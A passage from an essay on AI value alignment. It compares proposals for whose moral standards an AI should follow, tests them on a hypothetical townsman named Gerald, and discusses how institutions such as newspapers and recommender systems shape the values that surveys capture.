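| Armstrong's agenda | the person's | around one moment | a standard method that designers choose |
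| Delegation chain | the person's, then each delegate's | one day at a time | today's person picks the first delegate |
| Moral graph | a majority of those who judge a move | during the survey | ordinary reactions to short stories |

Gerald's case shows how much depends on the choice. The initial rule and Armstrong's agenda both preserve his contempt. The delegation chain preserves it as long as he and his successors delegate to people who share it, though one of them might grow curious about the far bank. The moral graph might overrule him if people from both banks took part, because most of them could judge fairness wiser than loyalty. Many of us would be glad of that correction, but it would be based on his neighbours' standards rather than his own.

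More recently, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, including Klingefjord and Lowe, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using richer, "thick" models of what people value. Institutions matter because people don't form their standards alone. If the local newspaper in Gerald's town makes its money from stories about the wickedness of the far bank, and a recommender system shows people whichever stories they click on, any survey of the town will reflect their influence. It makes sense to look at the newspaper and the recommender system as well as the AI that uses the survey. But someone then has to decide which institutions improve people's standards and which corrupt them, and the townspeople may be quite happy with their newspaper.
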